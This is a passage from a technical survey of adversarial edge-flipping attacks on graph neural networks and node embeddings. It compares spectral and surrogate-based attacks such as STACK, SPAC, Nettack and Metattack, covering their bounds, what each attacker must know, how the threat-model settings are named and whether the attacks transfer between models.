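$$\|(S')^k-S^k\|_F\ \ge\ \left|\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\lambda_i')^{2k}}-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i^{2k}}\right| .$$

For a symmetric $S$, each square root is the size of the corresponding matrix power, and the inequality holds because two matrices must differ by at least the difference in their sizes. In their 2020 preprint, Xu and colleagues set α to ½, which makes $S$ symmetric, before stating the bound. The 2022 version wrongly states it for every α. Suppose nine hubs all link to the same 100 nodes, and a separate group of 1,000 nodes is fully connected. Linking every hub to every member of the group adds less than 2% to the number of edges. With α = 1 and $k=1$,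 this changes the filter by 0.30, which is less than the bound's minimum of 0.47.

### What the score measures when k is 1

The sum $\sum_i\lambda_i^{2k}$ has a simple meaning. It adds up, over all nodes, the probability that a random walker returns to its starting node after $2k$ steps. For $k=1$ this needs no eigenvalues at all:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2=\sum_i\frac1{d_i^2}+2\sum_{\text{edges }ij}\frac1{d_id_j},$$

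where the degrees include self-connections and the last sum does not. On the path, the right-hand side is 1.61. Closing the path into a ring lowers it to 1.33, so STACK's score for that flip is $|\sqrt{1.33}-\sqrt{1.61}|$, or about 0.11.

Xu and colleagues use $k=1$ throughout their experiments. In that setting the ideal score depends only on the degrees at the two ends of each edge, and an attacker could compute it exactly for any flip. The original objective also takes little computation, since one flip changes only the rows and columns of $S$ that belong to its two endpoints. Xu and colleagues justify the relaxation partly by how much computation an eigenvalue decomposition takes, but neither quantity requires one when $k=1$. Their approximations could be worthwhile for larger $k$, which brings in longer walks.

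### Accounting for earlier flips

Like Bojchevski and Günnemann, Xu and colleagues sample 20,000 candidate pairs and estimate the new eigenvalues with the first-order formula. They then flip the best candidate one at a time, rather than taking all the top candidates at once. After each flip, they update the eigenvalues and eigenvectors and score the remaining candidates again, so each new score accounts for the flips already made.

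Updating the eigenvectors with standard perturbation theory takes about $N^2$ operations per eigenvector on a graph of $N$ nodes, and fails if eigenvalues repeat. STACK uses a shortcut based on power iteration, a method that finds eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying by a matrix. It multiplies the old eigenvector once by the new transition matrix and divides by |λ|:

$$u'\approx\mathrm{sign}(\lambda)\,u+\frac{(P'-P)u}{|\lambda|},\qquad P=D^{-1}A .$$

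When λ = 0, only $(P'-P)u$ remains, rescaled to length one. Flipping the edge between $p$ and $q$ changes only entries $p$ and $q$ of each eigenvector, apart from signs and scaling, because only those two nodes' neighbours change.

When pattern $z$ mixes into pattern $y$, this shortcut effectively divides by $\lambda_y$ instead of the gap $\lambda_y-\lambda_z$. Its estimate of the mixing is accurate when $\lambda_z$ is near 0, is too small when $\lambda_z$ is close to $\lambda_y$, and has the wrong sign when $\lambda_z>\lambda_y>0$.

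Errors build up over hundreds of flips, so STACK includes a restart. Correct eigenvectors satisfy $U'^\top D'U'=I$. After each flip, the attacker averages the absolute values of this product's off-diagonal entries and recomputes the exact eigenvectors if the average exceeds 0.03. This threshold is quite lenient, because with 2,810 nodes, an average overlap of 0.03 means that an eigenvector's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least 2.5 on average, when they should sum to 0.

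Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on random graphs of 1,000 nodes with ten flips. The estimated eigenvalues followed the true ones closely with restarts but tended to overstate the change without them. On Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, the correlation between the original objective and the estimated lower bound was between 0.85 and 0.91. So the relaxed score tracks changes in the filter on these graphs, although the correlation doesn't measure whether those changes hurt a classifier.

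### SPAC and spectral distance

STACK's score adds up the eigenvalues before comparing the two graphs, so an increase in one can cancel a decrease in another. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, compare them one by one. They sort the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of each graph's normalised Laplacian and define the spectral distance as

$$\mathcal D=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\mu_i'-\mu_i)^2}.$$

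These attacks start from the change in the filter's response, $\|g(\mu)-g(\mu')\|$, and approximate one GCN layer with $g(\mu)=1-\mu$. The constants cancel, leaving the change in the eigenvalues, $\|\mu-\mu'\|$.

The Hoffman–Wielandt theorem guarantees that, for symmetric matrices, this distance is never larger than the change in the matrix. It is also never smaller than STACK's score if both use the same matrix and $k=1$. Both are then lower bounds on the change in the matrix, and spectral distance is the tighter one. When the path with self-connections becomes a ring, STACK's score is 0.11, the distance between the sorted eigenvalues is 0.44 and the filter changes by 0.55. SPAC's own matrix leaves out self-connections, so its distance for this flip is 0.71.

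To find good flips, Lin and colleagues temporarily allow fractional ones. A value $b_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 says how much of an absent edge to add, or how much of an existing edge to remove. The attack then has four steps:

1. Start from some set of fractional flips.
2. Compute the spectral distance and its gradient with respect to every $b_{ij}$.
3. Move the values in the direction that increases the distance, then project them back so that they stay between 0 and 1 and their total stays within the budget.
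4. After 100 rounds of steps 2 and 3, treat each $b_{ij}$ as a probability and decide at random whether to make the whole flip.

The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal D}{\partial b_{ij}}=\sum_k\frac{\mu_k'-\mu_k}{\mathcal D}\;v_k'^\top\frac{\partial L'}{\partial b_{ij}}v_k',$$

where $L'$ is the altered graph's normalised Laplacian and $v_k'$ are its unit-length eigenvectors. At the clean graph this is zero divided by zero, so the attack can't start there. The formula also requires distinct eigenvalues, and Lin and colleagues add a little random noise to the adjacency matrix to separate any that coincide.

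Converting fractional edges to whole ones can lose much of the distance. Half of the edge 1-4 moves the path's middle eigenvalues from ±½ to ±⅙, a distance of 0.47. Adding the whole edge with probability ½ gives a distance of 0 or 0.71, with an average of 0.35. On a large graph with hundreds of sampled edges, these differences may even out, but the sampled graph is not guaranteed to be as far from the clean graph as the fractional one was.

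### Cutting the cost from n³ to n²

A full decomposition of a graph with $n$ nodes takes about $n^3$ operations, and SPAC needs one in every round. A cheaper version, SPAC-approx, keeps only the 128 smallest and 64 largest Laplacian eigenvalues. The Lanczos algorithm finds $k$ such eigenvalues in about $kn^2$ operations. SPAC-approx also recomputes them only every ten rounds and uses first-order estimates in between. The total for $T$ rounds falls to about

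$$\left(1+\frac{k_1+k_2}{m}\right)Tn^2,$$

with $k_1=128$, $k_2=64$ and $m=10$. On Cora, this cut the average running time from 213 seconds to 75. The $n^2$ remains because there is a fractional value for every pair of nodes.

Lin and colleagues' first-order estimate has an unnecessary term. It treats the normalised Laplacian as part of a generalised eigenvalue problem, with the matrix's row sums in place of degrees, but those row sums can all be zero. The simpler estimate $v^\top(L'-L)v$ is enough. The path's Laplacian eigenvalue of 0.5 becomes 1 in the ring; the simpler estimate gives 1.03 and theirs gives 1.09.

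Keeping only the two ends of the spectrum is a common shortcut. According to *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025), a small subset of eigenvalues and eigenvectors is enough for many tasks. But the eigenvalues that best describe a graph may not be the ones that a flip changes most. In the path, only the middle two eigenvalues change when an added edge closes it into a ring, so an attacker who kept just the smallest and largest would see no change.

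### Rewiring the path

A graph's eigenvalues don't depend on which node occupies which position. For example, removing edges 1-2 and 3-4 from the path 1-2-3-4 and adding 1-3 and 2-4 takes four edge flips and produces the path 1-3-2-4. This swaps nodes 2 and 3 but keeps the graph's shape, so every eigenvalue is unchanged. However, node 1 now has node 3 as its neighbour instead of node 2, node 4 has node 2 instead of node 3, and all four nodes keep their old features.

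Suppose again that nodes 1 and 2 belong to one class and have a feature value of 1, while nodes 3 and 4 belong to the other and have a value of 0. After one GCN mixing step on the clean path, the filtered values of nodes 1 to 4 are 0.91, 0.74, 0.33 and 0, so any threshold between 0.33 and 0.74 separates the classes. After the rewiring, the values are 0.50, 0.33, 0.74 and 0.41. A threshold of 0.54, chosen on the clean graph, now misclassifies three of the four nodes. Retraining can't fix this because no threshold on the new values separates the classes.

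The table compares this rewiring with two single flips. The class gap, which is 0.41 on the clean path, is the lowest filtered value among nodes 1 and 2 minus the highest among nodes 3 and 4. The change in the GCN filter is $\|S'-S\|_F$ with α = ½.

| Change to the path | Flips | SPAC's distance | STACK's score, k = 1 | Change in the GCN filter | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1-4, making a ring | 1 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
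| Remove 2-3, leaving two pairs | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Rewire to 1-3-2-4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | −0.41 |

Neither eigenvalue score detects the rewiring, although it changes the filter most and is the only one of the three that makes the classes inseparable. DW3 doesn't detect it either, because the degrees and the number of edges also stay the same. STACK's original objective would detect the rewiring, so the failure comes from relaxing that objective to eigenvalues.

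Exact swaps like this are rare in real networks, but the same problem arises in part whenever flips move edges between nodes with similar positions in the graph. Whether such a swap should count as a change depends on what the nodes represent. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, point out that the numbering of points in a 3D mesh is arbitrary, whereas a node in a social network is a particular user. For node classification, it matters which user has which friends, so the swap counts as a change.

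The first two rows show the opposite problem. SPAC gives exactly the same score to the ring and to the two separate pairs left by removing edge 2-3, although the ring brings the classes closer together and the removal pulls them apart. STACK even ranks the removal higher, although deleting the only edge between the classes is helpful and is what someone cleaning up the graph might do. Spectral distance squares each eigenvalue's change, so it ignores the direction, and it uses no labels or features that could distinguish the two cases.

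The theory that Lin and colleagues cite in support of SPAC distinguishes between raising and lowering eigenvalues. One result ties a GCN's generalisation gap, the difference between its errors on training data and new data, to the largest Laplacian eigenvalue, and another gives an error estimate inversely proportional to the second-smallest. Taken at face value, these results would suggest raising the largest eigenvalue and lowering the second-smallest, rather than moving all the eigenvalues as far as possible in either direction.

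Large spectral changes may still tend to be harmful on graphs with clear communities. On a random geometric graph, where nearby points share edges, SPAC mostly added edges between clusters and removed edges within them. If the clusters match the classes, these edge changes give many nodes misleading neighbours. The same changes could help the classifier on a graph where neighbours usually belong to different classes.

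### Which flips disturb a filter most

Kenlay and colleagues approach the matter from the defender's side and ask when a fixed filter is safe. They compare the clean and altered filters directly, so their measure includes the eigenvectors. Write $\|\cdot\|_2$ for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For many common filters, there is a constant $C$ such that

$$\|g(L')-g(L)\|_2\le C\,\|L'-L\|_2 .$$

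If a filter applies the normalised adjacency matrix $K$ times, $C=K$. The right-hand side in turn has a bound in terms of what happens around each node $u$:

$$\|L'-L\|_2\le\max_u\left\{\frac{r_u}{\sqrt{d_u\delta_u}}+\frac{a_u}{\sqrt{d_u'\delta_u'}}+\frac{\rho_u}{1-\rho_u}\cdot\frac{d_u-r_u}{\sqrt{d_u\delta_u}}\right\}.$$

Here $r_u$ and $a_u$ are the numbers of edges removed and added at $u$, and $\delta_u$ is the smallest degree among the neighbours of $u$. The third term covers the edges that stay but change weight because degrees change. Its factor $\rho_u$ is the largest relative change in degree among $u$ and its neighbours, and must be below 1.

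The first term is smaller when degrees are higher. Removing one edge contributes 0.5 if $u$ and its lowest-degree neighbour both have two neighbours, and 0.01 if both have 100. Because of the maximum over nodes, flips have less effect if the attacker spreads them out than if the attacker concentrates them around one node. A filter is therefore stable when the flips are scattered and join or separate well-connected nodes.

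If the flips preserve every degree, the third term vanishes. In the rewired path, each node loses one edge and gains one, and the bound is $\sqrt2$. The true value of $\|L'-L\|_2$ is also $\sqrt2$, compared with 0.57 for the ring. The largest possible value for any two graphs is 2, so by this measure the rewiring that both eigenvalue scores miss is a large change.

An upper bound can show that some flips are safe but not that the others are dangerous, so Kenlay and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic 100-node graphs. They changed a tenth of the edges and measured the effect on a filter that removes noise from smooth signals. Of the strategies they tried, a gradient-based attack changed the output most. On graphs with a few large hubs, it targeted low-degree nodes, and on graphs where all nodes have the same degree, it tended to add edges next to each other. Both patterns agree with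 the bound, although the bound was often loose, especially on the graphs with hubs.

This gives an attacker a simple rule that doesn't require eigenvalues, but it concerns the filter's output rather than a classifier's accuracy. The filter was also fixed, as in an evasion attack. A poorly connected node is easy to disturb, but changing its features may affect few predictions besides its own.

### Bringing the eigenvectors back

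Lin and colleagues acknowledge that SPAC doesn't control the eigenvectors and suggest extending it to do so. Two papers from 2026 use eigenvectors to measure or cause a change in a model's output, though neither uses an edge-flipping attack.

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) adds new nodes to the graph after training. The attacker sees the model's outputs $Z$ for the clean graph and tries to change them as much as possible. For a two-layer SGC and new nodes with all-zero features, the squared change in the outputs is $\|BB^\top X\Theta\|_F^2$, where $B$ contains the weights of the new edges. If the size of $B$ is limited, the change is largest when every column of $B$ is a multiple of the leading eigenvector of $X\Theta(X\Theta)^\top$. An attacker who can't see the trained weights $\Theta$ uses the leading eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$ instead. Unlike a list of eigenvalues, this eigenvector has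 an entry for each node, so the attacker can use it to choose where to attach the new edges.

Even so, Kohli and Sikdar note that a large change in the outputs may not change any predictions, because each node's highest-scoring class may stay the same. Their results suggest that the eigenvector adds only modestly to the damage. When they added 10% more nodes to Cora, SGC's accuracy fell by 58.7 percentage points with the eigenvector and by 56.4 with random edge weights. With 1% more nodes, random weights did slightly more damage than the eigenvector on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed.

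*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats changes to node features. It writes the change as $\Delta X=\sum_i v_i\epsilon_i^\top$, where the $v_i$ are eigenvectors of the graph's filter and each $\epsilon_i$ says how pattern $i$ affects the different features. For a linear model $\hat A^LXW$ with $L$ layers, the squared change in the output is then

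$$\sum_{i,j}\mu_i\,\omega_j\,(w_j^\top\epsilon_i)^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\hat A^{2L}$, and $\omega_j$ and $w_j$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $WW^\top$. A change has a large effect only if it lines up both with patterns that the graph lets through and with features that the trained weights use. STACK and SPAC have no access to the weights, and by keeping only the eigenvalues they also discard the part of the alignment that an attacker could compute from the graph and features alone.

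## What each attack must know, and what counts as a surrogate

STACK and SPAC don't use the victim's weights because their attackers can't see them. An attacker who knows the classes of some nodes can train a substitute model and use its weights instead. Papers on graph attacks call such a substitute a surrogate, but they also use the word for other things, and they differ on how much knowledge some attacks require.

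### Three meanings of "surrogate"

A surrogate is usually a model that the attacker trains in place of the victim. Bojchevski and Günnemann use the word differently when they call DW3 a "surrogate loss". DW3 is a formula that replaces DW1, which takes much longer to compute, and the attacker can evaluate DW3 without training anything. GF-Attack's upper bound and STACK's lower bound also replace quantities that are harder to compute.

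An attacker may also assume a type of victim model. GF-Attack has one score for GCNs and another for DeepWalk, each based on the filter of the assumed model, which doesn't have to be trained. The assumed model plays much the same role as a trained surrogate, because the attacker targets the wrong filter if the guess is wrong.

One attack can involve all three. Nettack assumes that the victim uses graph convolution, trains a simplified GCN and maximises what its paper calls a surrogate loss. Attacks are usually classed as surrogate-based or surrogate-free only by whether they train a surrogate model. DW3 is surrogate-free in this sense because it trains no model, although it is a surrogate loss and assumes that the victim is DeepWalk.

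### Nettack

Nettack comes from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, and researchers still test it, for instance in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026). It tries to make the victim misclassify one target node $t$. The attacker starts with a two-layer GCN and removes the nonlinear function between the layers, which leaves SGC with two mixing steps:

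$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}(S^2XW).$$

Here $S$ is the GCN's mixing matrix, with self-connections. The attacker trains $W$ on the labelled nodes of the clean graph and then keeps it fixed. If $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's class before the attack, the score of an altered graph is

$$\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}\big[S'^2XW\big]_{tc}-\big[S'^2XW\big]_{tc_{\text{old}}},$$

the value for the strongest wrong class minus the value for the original class. The softmax drops out because it shifts the logarithm of every class's probability by the same amount. A positive score means that the surrogate misclassifies the target.

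Take the path 1-2-3-4 again, with nodes 1 and 2 in one class and nodes 3 and 4 in the other. Give each class its own feature, and suppose that $W$ simply uses the amount of each feature as the value for its class. The scores for target node 2 are:

| Flip | Nettack's score for node 2 |
|---|---|
| None | −0.37 |
| Remove 2-3 | −1.00 |
| Add 1-4 | −0.11 |
| Add 2-4 | −0.09 |
| Remove 1-2 | 0.09 |

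Nettack gives different scores to removing edge 2-3 and adding edge 1-4, which SPAC scores equally. Adding 1-4 raises Nettack's score even though the new edge doesn't touch node 2, because a two-layer model draws on nodes two edges away. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack. Only removing 1-2 makes the surrogate misclassify node 2, and it leaves node 1 with no neighbours.

The attacker scores every allowed flip, makes the best one and repeats until the budget runs out. Because $XW$ stays constant, only the target's row of $S^2$ matters, and each of its entries takes constant time to update. Unlike the eigenvalue estimates in DW3, these scores are exact for the surrogate. Nettack can also change node features, and it rejects flips that noticeably alter the degree distribution.

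The attack needs labels for the nodes that train the surrogate, but for the target it can use the predicted class instead. In their experiments, Zügner and colleagues used 10% of the nodes for training and another 10% to decide when to stop training. The attacker uses these labels to learn the matrix $W$. On Cora-ML, with 2,879 features and seven classes, $W$ contains about 20,000 numbers that relate features to classes. GF-Attack uses a similar filter without $W$, so it has no way to measure whether a change in the filtered features makes a wrong class more likely.

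### Metattack and RL-S2V

Nettack's surrogate keeps its clean-graph weights, although a poisoned victim would retrain. Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, uses the same linear model but takes retraining into account, and it aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph. The attacker trains the surrogate by gradient descent for $T$ steps and then asks how its final loss depends on each entry of the adjacency matrix:

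$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dA'}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A'}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA'}.$$

The partial derivative with respect to $A'$ gives an edge's effect when the weights stay fixed, which is what matters for evasion. The other term gives its effect through the weights. To find it, the attacker works back through every training step, using

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA'}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA'}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA'}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(A',\theta_t),$$

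where α is the learning rate. Zügner and Günnemann used 100 steps. The attacker reverses the sign of the result for existing edges, which they can only remove, and makes the flip with the highest value. They then train a new surrogate from random weights and repeat. A budget of 399 flips on Cora-ML therefore takes 399 training runs, whereas testing each possible first flip by retraining would take 3.9 million.

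Metattack has two main versions. Meta-Train maximises the error on the labelled nodes. Meta-Self uses a surrogate to predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes, then maximises the error against those predictions. Both need true labels to train the surrogate.

The damage also depends on which labels the attacker has. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that Metattack concentrates its flips around the training nodes. On Cora, with a budget of 20% of the edges, it made more flips between training nodes than there were original edges between them. The poisoned graph cut a GCN's accuracy to 55.9%, but a GCN trained on the validation nodes instead reached 80.5%. Metattack was therefore much more effective in this test because it knew which nodes the victim would train on, and an attacker who labels a different set of nodes may do much less damage.

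*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, which learns by trial and error which edges to flip, choosing one end of each edge and then the other. It receives a reward of 1 if the victim misclassifies the target after the last flip and −1 otherwise. It therefore needs to query the victim while it learns, but can then attack new targets without queries. The model it trains chooses flips and doesn't imitate the victim.

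### Training a model without labels

An attacker without labels or predictions can still construct a surrogate by training it on the graph's structure or on made-up labels. Chang and colleagues' 2019 claim that such an attacker can't construct one is therefore too strong, and the same passage in the extended version of their paper omits it.

*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* had already described an attack of this kind, Opt-attack, in 2018. It treats DeepWalk and LINE as factorisations of a matrix $Z$ into node vectors $X_i$ and context vectors $Y_j$. When training has finished, the error can't fall any further, so the vectors must satisfy

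$$\sum_{j\in\Omega_i}(Z_{ij}-X_iY_j^\top)Y_j=0,$$

where $\Omega_i$ contains the nonzero entries in row $i$. Differentiating this condition shows how a node's vector moves when one entry of $Z$ changes, if the context vectors stay where they are:

$$\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}}=\Big(\sum_{j'\in\Omega_i}Y_{j'}Y_{j'}^\top\Big)^{-1}Y_j .$$

The chain rule then relates the attacker's goal, such as making a certain link look likely, to the edges. Metattack follows all of training, whereas Opt-attack uses only the condition that holds at the end. Opt-attack also treats the degrees as constants, although every edge flip changes two of them. For LINE, the derivative of $Z_{ij}$ with respect to an edge is $1/A_{ij}$, which is undefined when the edge is absent, so the formula gives no usable value for edges the attacker might want to add.

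The attacker needs trained embeddings but no class labels. These embeddings are a copy of the victim if the victim is DeepWalk, and a surrogate if it is a GCN.

CLGA, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, trains on random variations of the graph. It makes two altered views, for example by dropping some edges and hiding some features, and uses a GCN to produce two vectors for each node $i$, $p_i$ from the first view and $q_i$ from the second. Let $s(p,q)=\exp(\beta(p,q)/\tau)$, where β measures the similarity of two vectors and τ is a constant. The loss for node $i$ in the first view is

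$$\log\Big(s(p_i,q_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\big[s(p_i,p_j)+s(p_i,q_j)\big]\Big)-\log s(p_i,q_i).$$

Training pulls a node's two vectors together and pushes the vectors of different nodes apart. After training, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each entry of the two views' adjacency matrices and adds the two gradients. Adding them helps cancel the effects of the random changes. For example, if an edge is missing from only one view, its two gradients tend to have opposite signs. The attacker sums over several pairs of views, makes the most promising flip and trains again, so flipping 5% of Cora's 5,278 edges takes about 260 training runs.

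CLGA computes its gradient with the trained weights held fixed. Like Nettack, it doesn't account for how a flip would change the weights in the next round of training, but it retrains after each flip to correct for those already made.

Zhan and Pei's own attack, Black-Box Gradient Attack, keeps Metattack's gradient method but replaces the true labels with pseudo-labels. It groups the nodes by spectral clustering, which uses Laplacian eigenvectors, and treats each group as a class. A linear GCN trained on these pseudo-labels then predicts the nodes' classes. To avoid depending on one training set, the attacker divides the nodes into $k$ parts, trains on each part in turn and computes Metattack-style gradients for the loss on the rest. The attacker adds up the $k$ scores for each edge flip and discards flips whose scores vary too much between parts. The attack also does not connect nodes with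 very dissimilar features, because some defences delete such edges. Its weakness is that it assumes the clusters resemble the victim's classes, which is plausible for citation graphs but not for networks where most links join different classes.

An attacker can also combine these ideas. Metacon (2024) adds a contrastive loss to a surrogate.

### What each attack uses

Every attack below requires the edges of the graph. The columns show what else each one uses.

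| Attack | Node features | Class labels | Queries to the victim | Trained model | Assumed victim type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW3 | no | no | no | none | DeepWalk |
| A_class | no | yes, including the target's | no | classifiers on clean embeddings | DeepWalk followed by a classifier |
| GF-Attack | yes | no | no | none | GCN or DeepWalk family |
| STACK | no | no | no | none | none |
| SPAC | no | no | no | none | models with a GCN-like filter |
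| Nettack | yes | training nodes | no | linear GCN | graph convolution |
| Metattack | yes | training nodes | no | linear GCN, new after each flip | graph convolution |
| RL-S2V | yes | practice targets | yes | a model that chooses flips | none |
| Opt-attack | no | no | no | DeepWalk or LINE embeddings | DeepWalk or LINE |
| CLGA | yes | no | no | contrastive encoder, new after each flip | contrastive learning |
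| Black-Box Gradient Attack | yes | pseudo-labels only | no | linear GCN | graph convolution |

Three of the attacks (Opt-attack, CLGA and Black-Box Gradient Attack) train a surrogate for the victim model without true labels, so an attack that needs no labels may still need a surrogate. A_class comes from the same paper as DW3 but needs more labels than Nettack does.

### One attack, several names

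Chang and colleagues sort attacks into three settings. A white-box attacker can see everything, including the victim's parameters. A practical white-box (or grey-box) attacker lacks the parameters and gradients but has labels and predictions. A restricted black-box attacker has only the edges and features and may assume the victim's type. Xu and colleagues use the term "strict black-box" for STACK's setting, in which the attacker cannot query the victim and does not know its type.

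Researchers put the same attacks in different categories. Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model, because they want to study the worst case. Chang and colleagues classify the pair's attack as restricted black-box. Both descriptions of DW3 are defensible, since the first concerns what the attacker is allowed to know and the second concerns what the formula uses. However, DW3 contains DeepWalk's window size and number of dimensions, which a restricted attacker would have to guess. The restricted label doesn't fit A_class at all.

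Nettack doesn't use the victim's predictions, and Zügner and colleagues state in their conference slides that it needs no access to the classifier. Chang and colleagues place it in the practical white-box setting, where the attacker can see those predictions, but Xu and colleagues' grey-box category, which gives the attacker labels but no queries, describes it better.

RL-S2V is the most confusing case. Dai and colleagues use "restrict black box" for an attacker who may query the victim about some samples and must then attack different ones. Chang and colleagues use almost the same name for a setting that forbids access to predictions, yet list RL-S2V under it. Xu and colleagues put it in a separate black-box category that allows queries.

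Such labels also affect claims of novelty. Zhan and Pei present their attack as the first to damage a whole graph's structure without queries, but the general attack with DW3 did this two years earlier. The label "strict" is also not quite absolute, because an attacker who follows Xu and colleagues' advice on STACK's score is again guessing the victim's type. They recommend one or two mixing steps for victims like GCNs and more steps to capture larger-scale patterns.

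### Seeing the whole graph but no labels

Some attacks assume that the attacker can see and edit the entire graph but doesn't know any node's class. Chang and colleagues argue that the input data is often all that an attacker can easily get. They give the example of a credit model whose users are anonymous and whose labels are hard to obtain. Xu and colleagues describe a bank that predicts credit risk from a network of loans, using a model that only its staff can access. A customer couldn't query that model or learn its type, which supports the assumption that the model is secret. But the customer couldn't see the network of loans either, and STACK needs all of it, so the example undermines the assumption that the graph is public.

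For many public graphs, the labels are easy to get too. A tenth of Cora-ML is 281 papers, and an attacker could assign them to research topics by reading their abstracts. Political blogs are even easier to label. The restricted setting makes most sense when the links are public and the classes are secret. An example is a social network where anyone can see who follows whom but only the company knows which accounts it has marked as spam, although spammers still know the class of their own accounts.

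An attacker is more likely to see part of the graph than all of it. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on a subgraph containing 30% of the nodes, including all the labelled ones, and then applied the resulting flips to the full graph. With a 10% budget, GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer. A partial view is a particular problem for spectral attacks because eigenvalues depend on the whole graph. An attacker who sees only nodes 1, 2 and 3 of the path would compute the eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1, while the full path has 1, ½, −½ and −1.

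Editing the graph is harder than seeing it. Someone with a few fake accounts can follow other people, but can't add or delete links between them. Nettack models this limit by allowing flips only at nodes the attacker controls. In the influencer experiments, these were five random neighbours of the target. Bojchevski and Günnemann imposed a similar limit on DW3 in their tests with protected nodes.

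Queries may be more realistic than the black-box papers suggest. Xu and colleagues expect defenders to notice and block queries, which is reasonable for a bank, but a social network that suggests friends shows its predictions to every user and often hides much of the graph. An attacker there sees some of the victim's outputs and only part of its input, the reverse of what the restricted black-box setting assumes.

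## Whether the edge flips transfer to other models, and why they might

An attacker who can neither see nor query the victim model depends on transfer, meaning that edge flips chosen for one model or loss also damage a different model. Bojchevski and Günnemann report transfer, as do Chang and colleagues, but the two groups tested different things.

The victim model may be deeper than the attacker assumed, with five layers instead of two. It may also have a different architecture, such as a GCN instead of DeepWalk, which often means that it learns from labels while the attacker's loss came from an unsupervised method. A list of edge flips can't transfer to another dataset, because the node pairs on the list don't exist in the new graph. Only the method for choosing flips, or a change to features that both graphs share, can transfer.

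In the four-node path, adding the edge 1-4 harms SGC, LINE and DeepWalk, but the damage ranges from a narrower margin between classes to complete failure. Suppose again that nodes 1 and 2 form one class, with a feature value of 1, and nodes 3 and 4 form the other, with a value of 0. The new edge shrinks the gap between the classes by 18% for SGC with one mixing step, 70% with two and 95% with five. The flip therefore harms deeper SGC models more, though SGC can still separate the classes at all three depths. LINE can't, because nodes 1 and 3 now have the same neighbours and get the same vector, although they belong to different classes. DeepWalk with a window of two can't tell any of the four nodes apart.

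### Edge removals chosen for DeepWalk

Bojchevski and Günnemann removed the 250 or 500 edges that DW3 ranks highest, then trained six victim models on the same altered graph. The victims were the two versions of DeepWalk, node2vec (a close relative of DeepWalk that uses biased random walks), spectral embedding, a GCN, and label propagation, which spreads the known labels along edges and uses no embeddings. The table gives the percentage change in each victim's F1 score for DW3 and for removing edges by eigenvector centrality.

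| Graph and removals | Edges chosen by | DeepWalk, factorisation | DeepWalk, skip-gram | node2vec | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 250 (3.1%) | DW3 | −3.59 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora, 250 (3.1%) | centrality | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.86 | −1.23 | −6.33 |
| Cora, 500 (6.3%) | DW3 | −5.22 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
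| Cora, 500 (6.3%) | centrality | −0.71 | −1.22 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −2.69 | −0.64 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | DW3 | −7.59 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −3.58 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | centrality | −0.40 | −1.16 | −0.26 | +0.11 | −1.08 | −0.70 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | DW3 | −9.68 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | centrality | −2.15 | −2.33 | −1.01 | +0.38 | −3.15 | −1.40 |

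DW3 did more damage than the centrality rule in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the GCN on Cora with 250 removals, where the centrality rule lowered the score by 6.33% and DW3 lowered it by 3.34%. Doubling the removals on that GCN made both attacks look weaker, and the centrality rule's effect fell to 0.64%. Both methods take edges from the top of a ranking, so the larger set should contain most or all of the smaller one. Removing more edges can occasionally help a classifier, but a swing of nearly six points looks more like variation between training runs. The swing is also larger than either effect DW3 had on that GCN. Because the table has no error bars, the Cora results are weak evidence of transfer to GCNs. The Citeseer results are stronger evidence, though most of that evidence is a single figure, the 8.61% drop after removing one edge in seven.

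Transfer to label propagation is much clearer. Label propagation lost 6.5% averaged over the four settings, as much as DeepWalk, although it is a supervised method that uses no embedding. The GCN lost 4.1% on average. Spectral embedding lost 3.7%, the least of all six, even though the attack is spectral and the embedding is made directly from eigenvectors. This may be because spectral embedding keeps the smoothest patterns of the graph, which DeepWalk also mostly keeps, while DW3 measures the remaining patterns.

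These experiments cover only edge removals, and the table omits PolBlogs, where adding links did the most damage to DeepWalk. The experiments also include no random removals for comparison, so the table doesn't show how much any victim model loses simply from having 3% to 14% fewer edges.

### One flip per target

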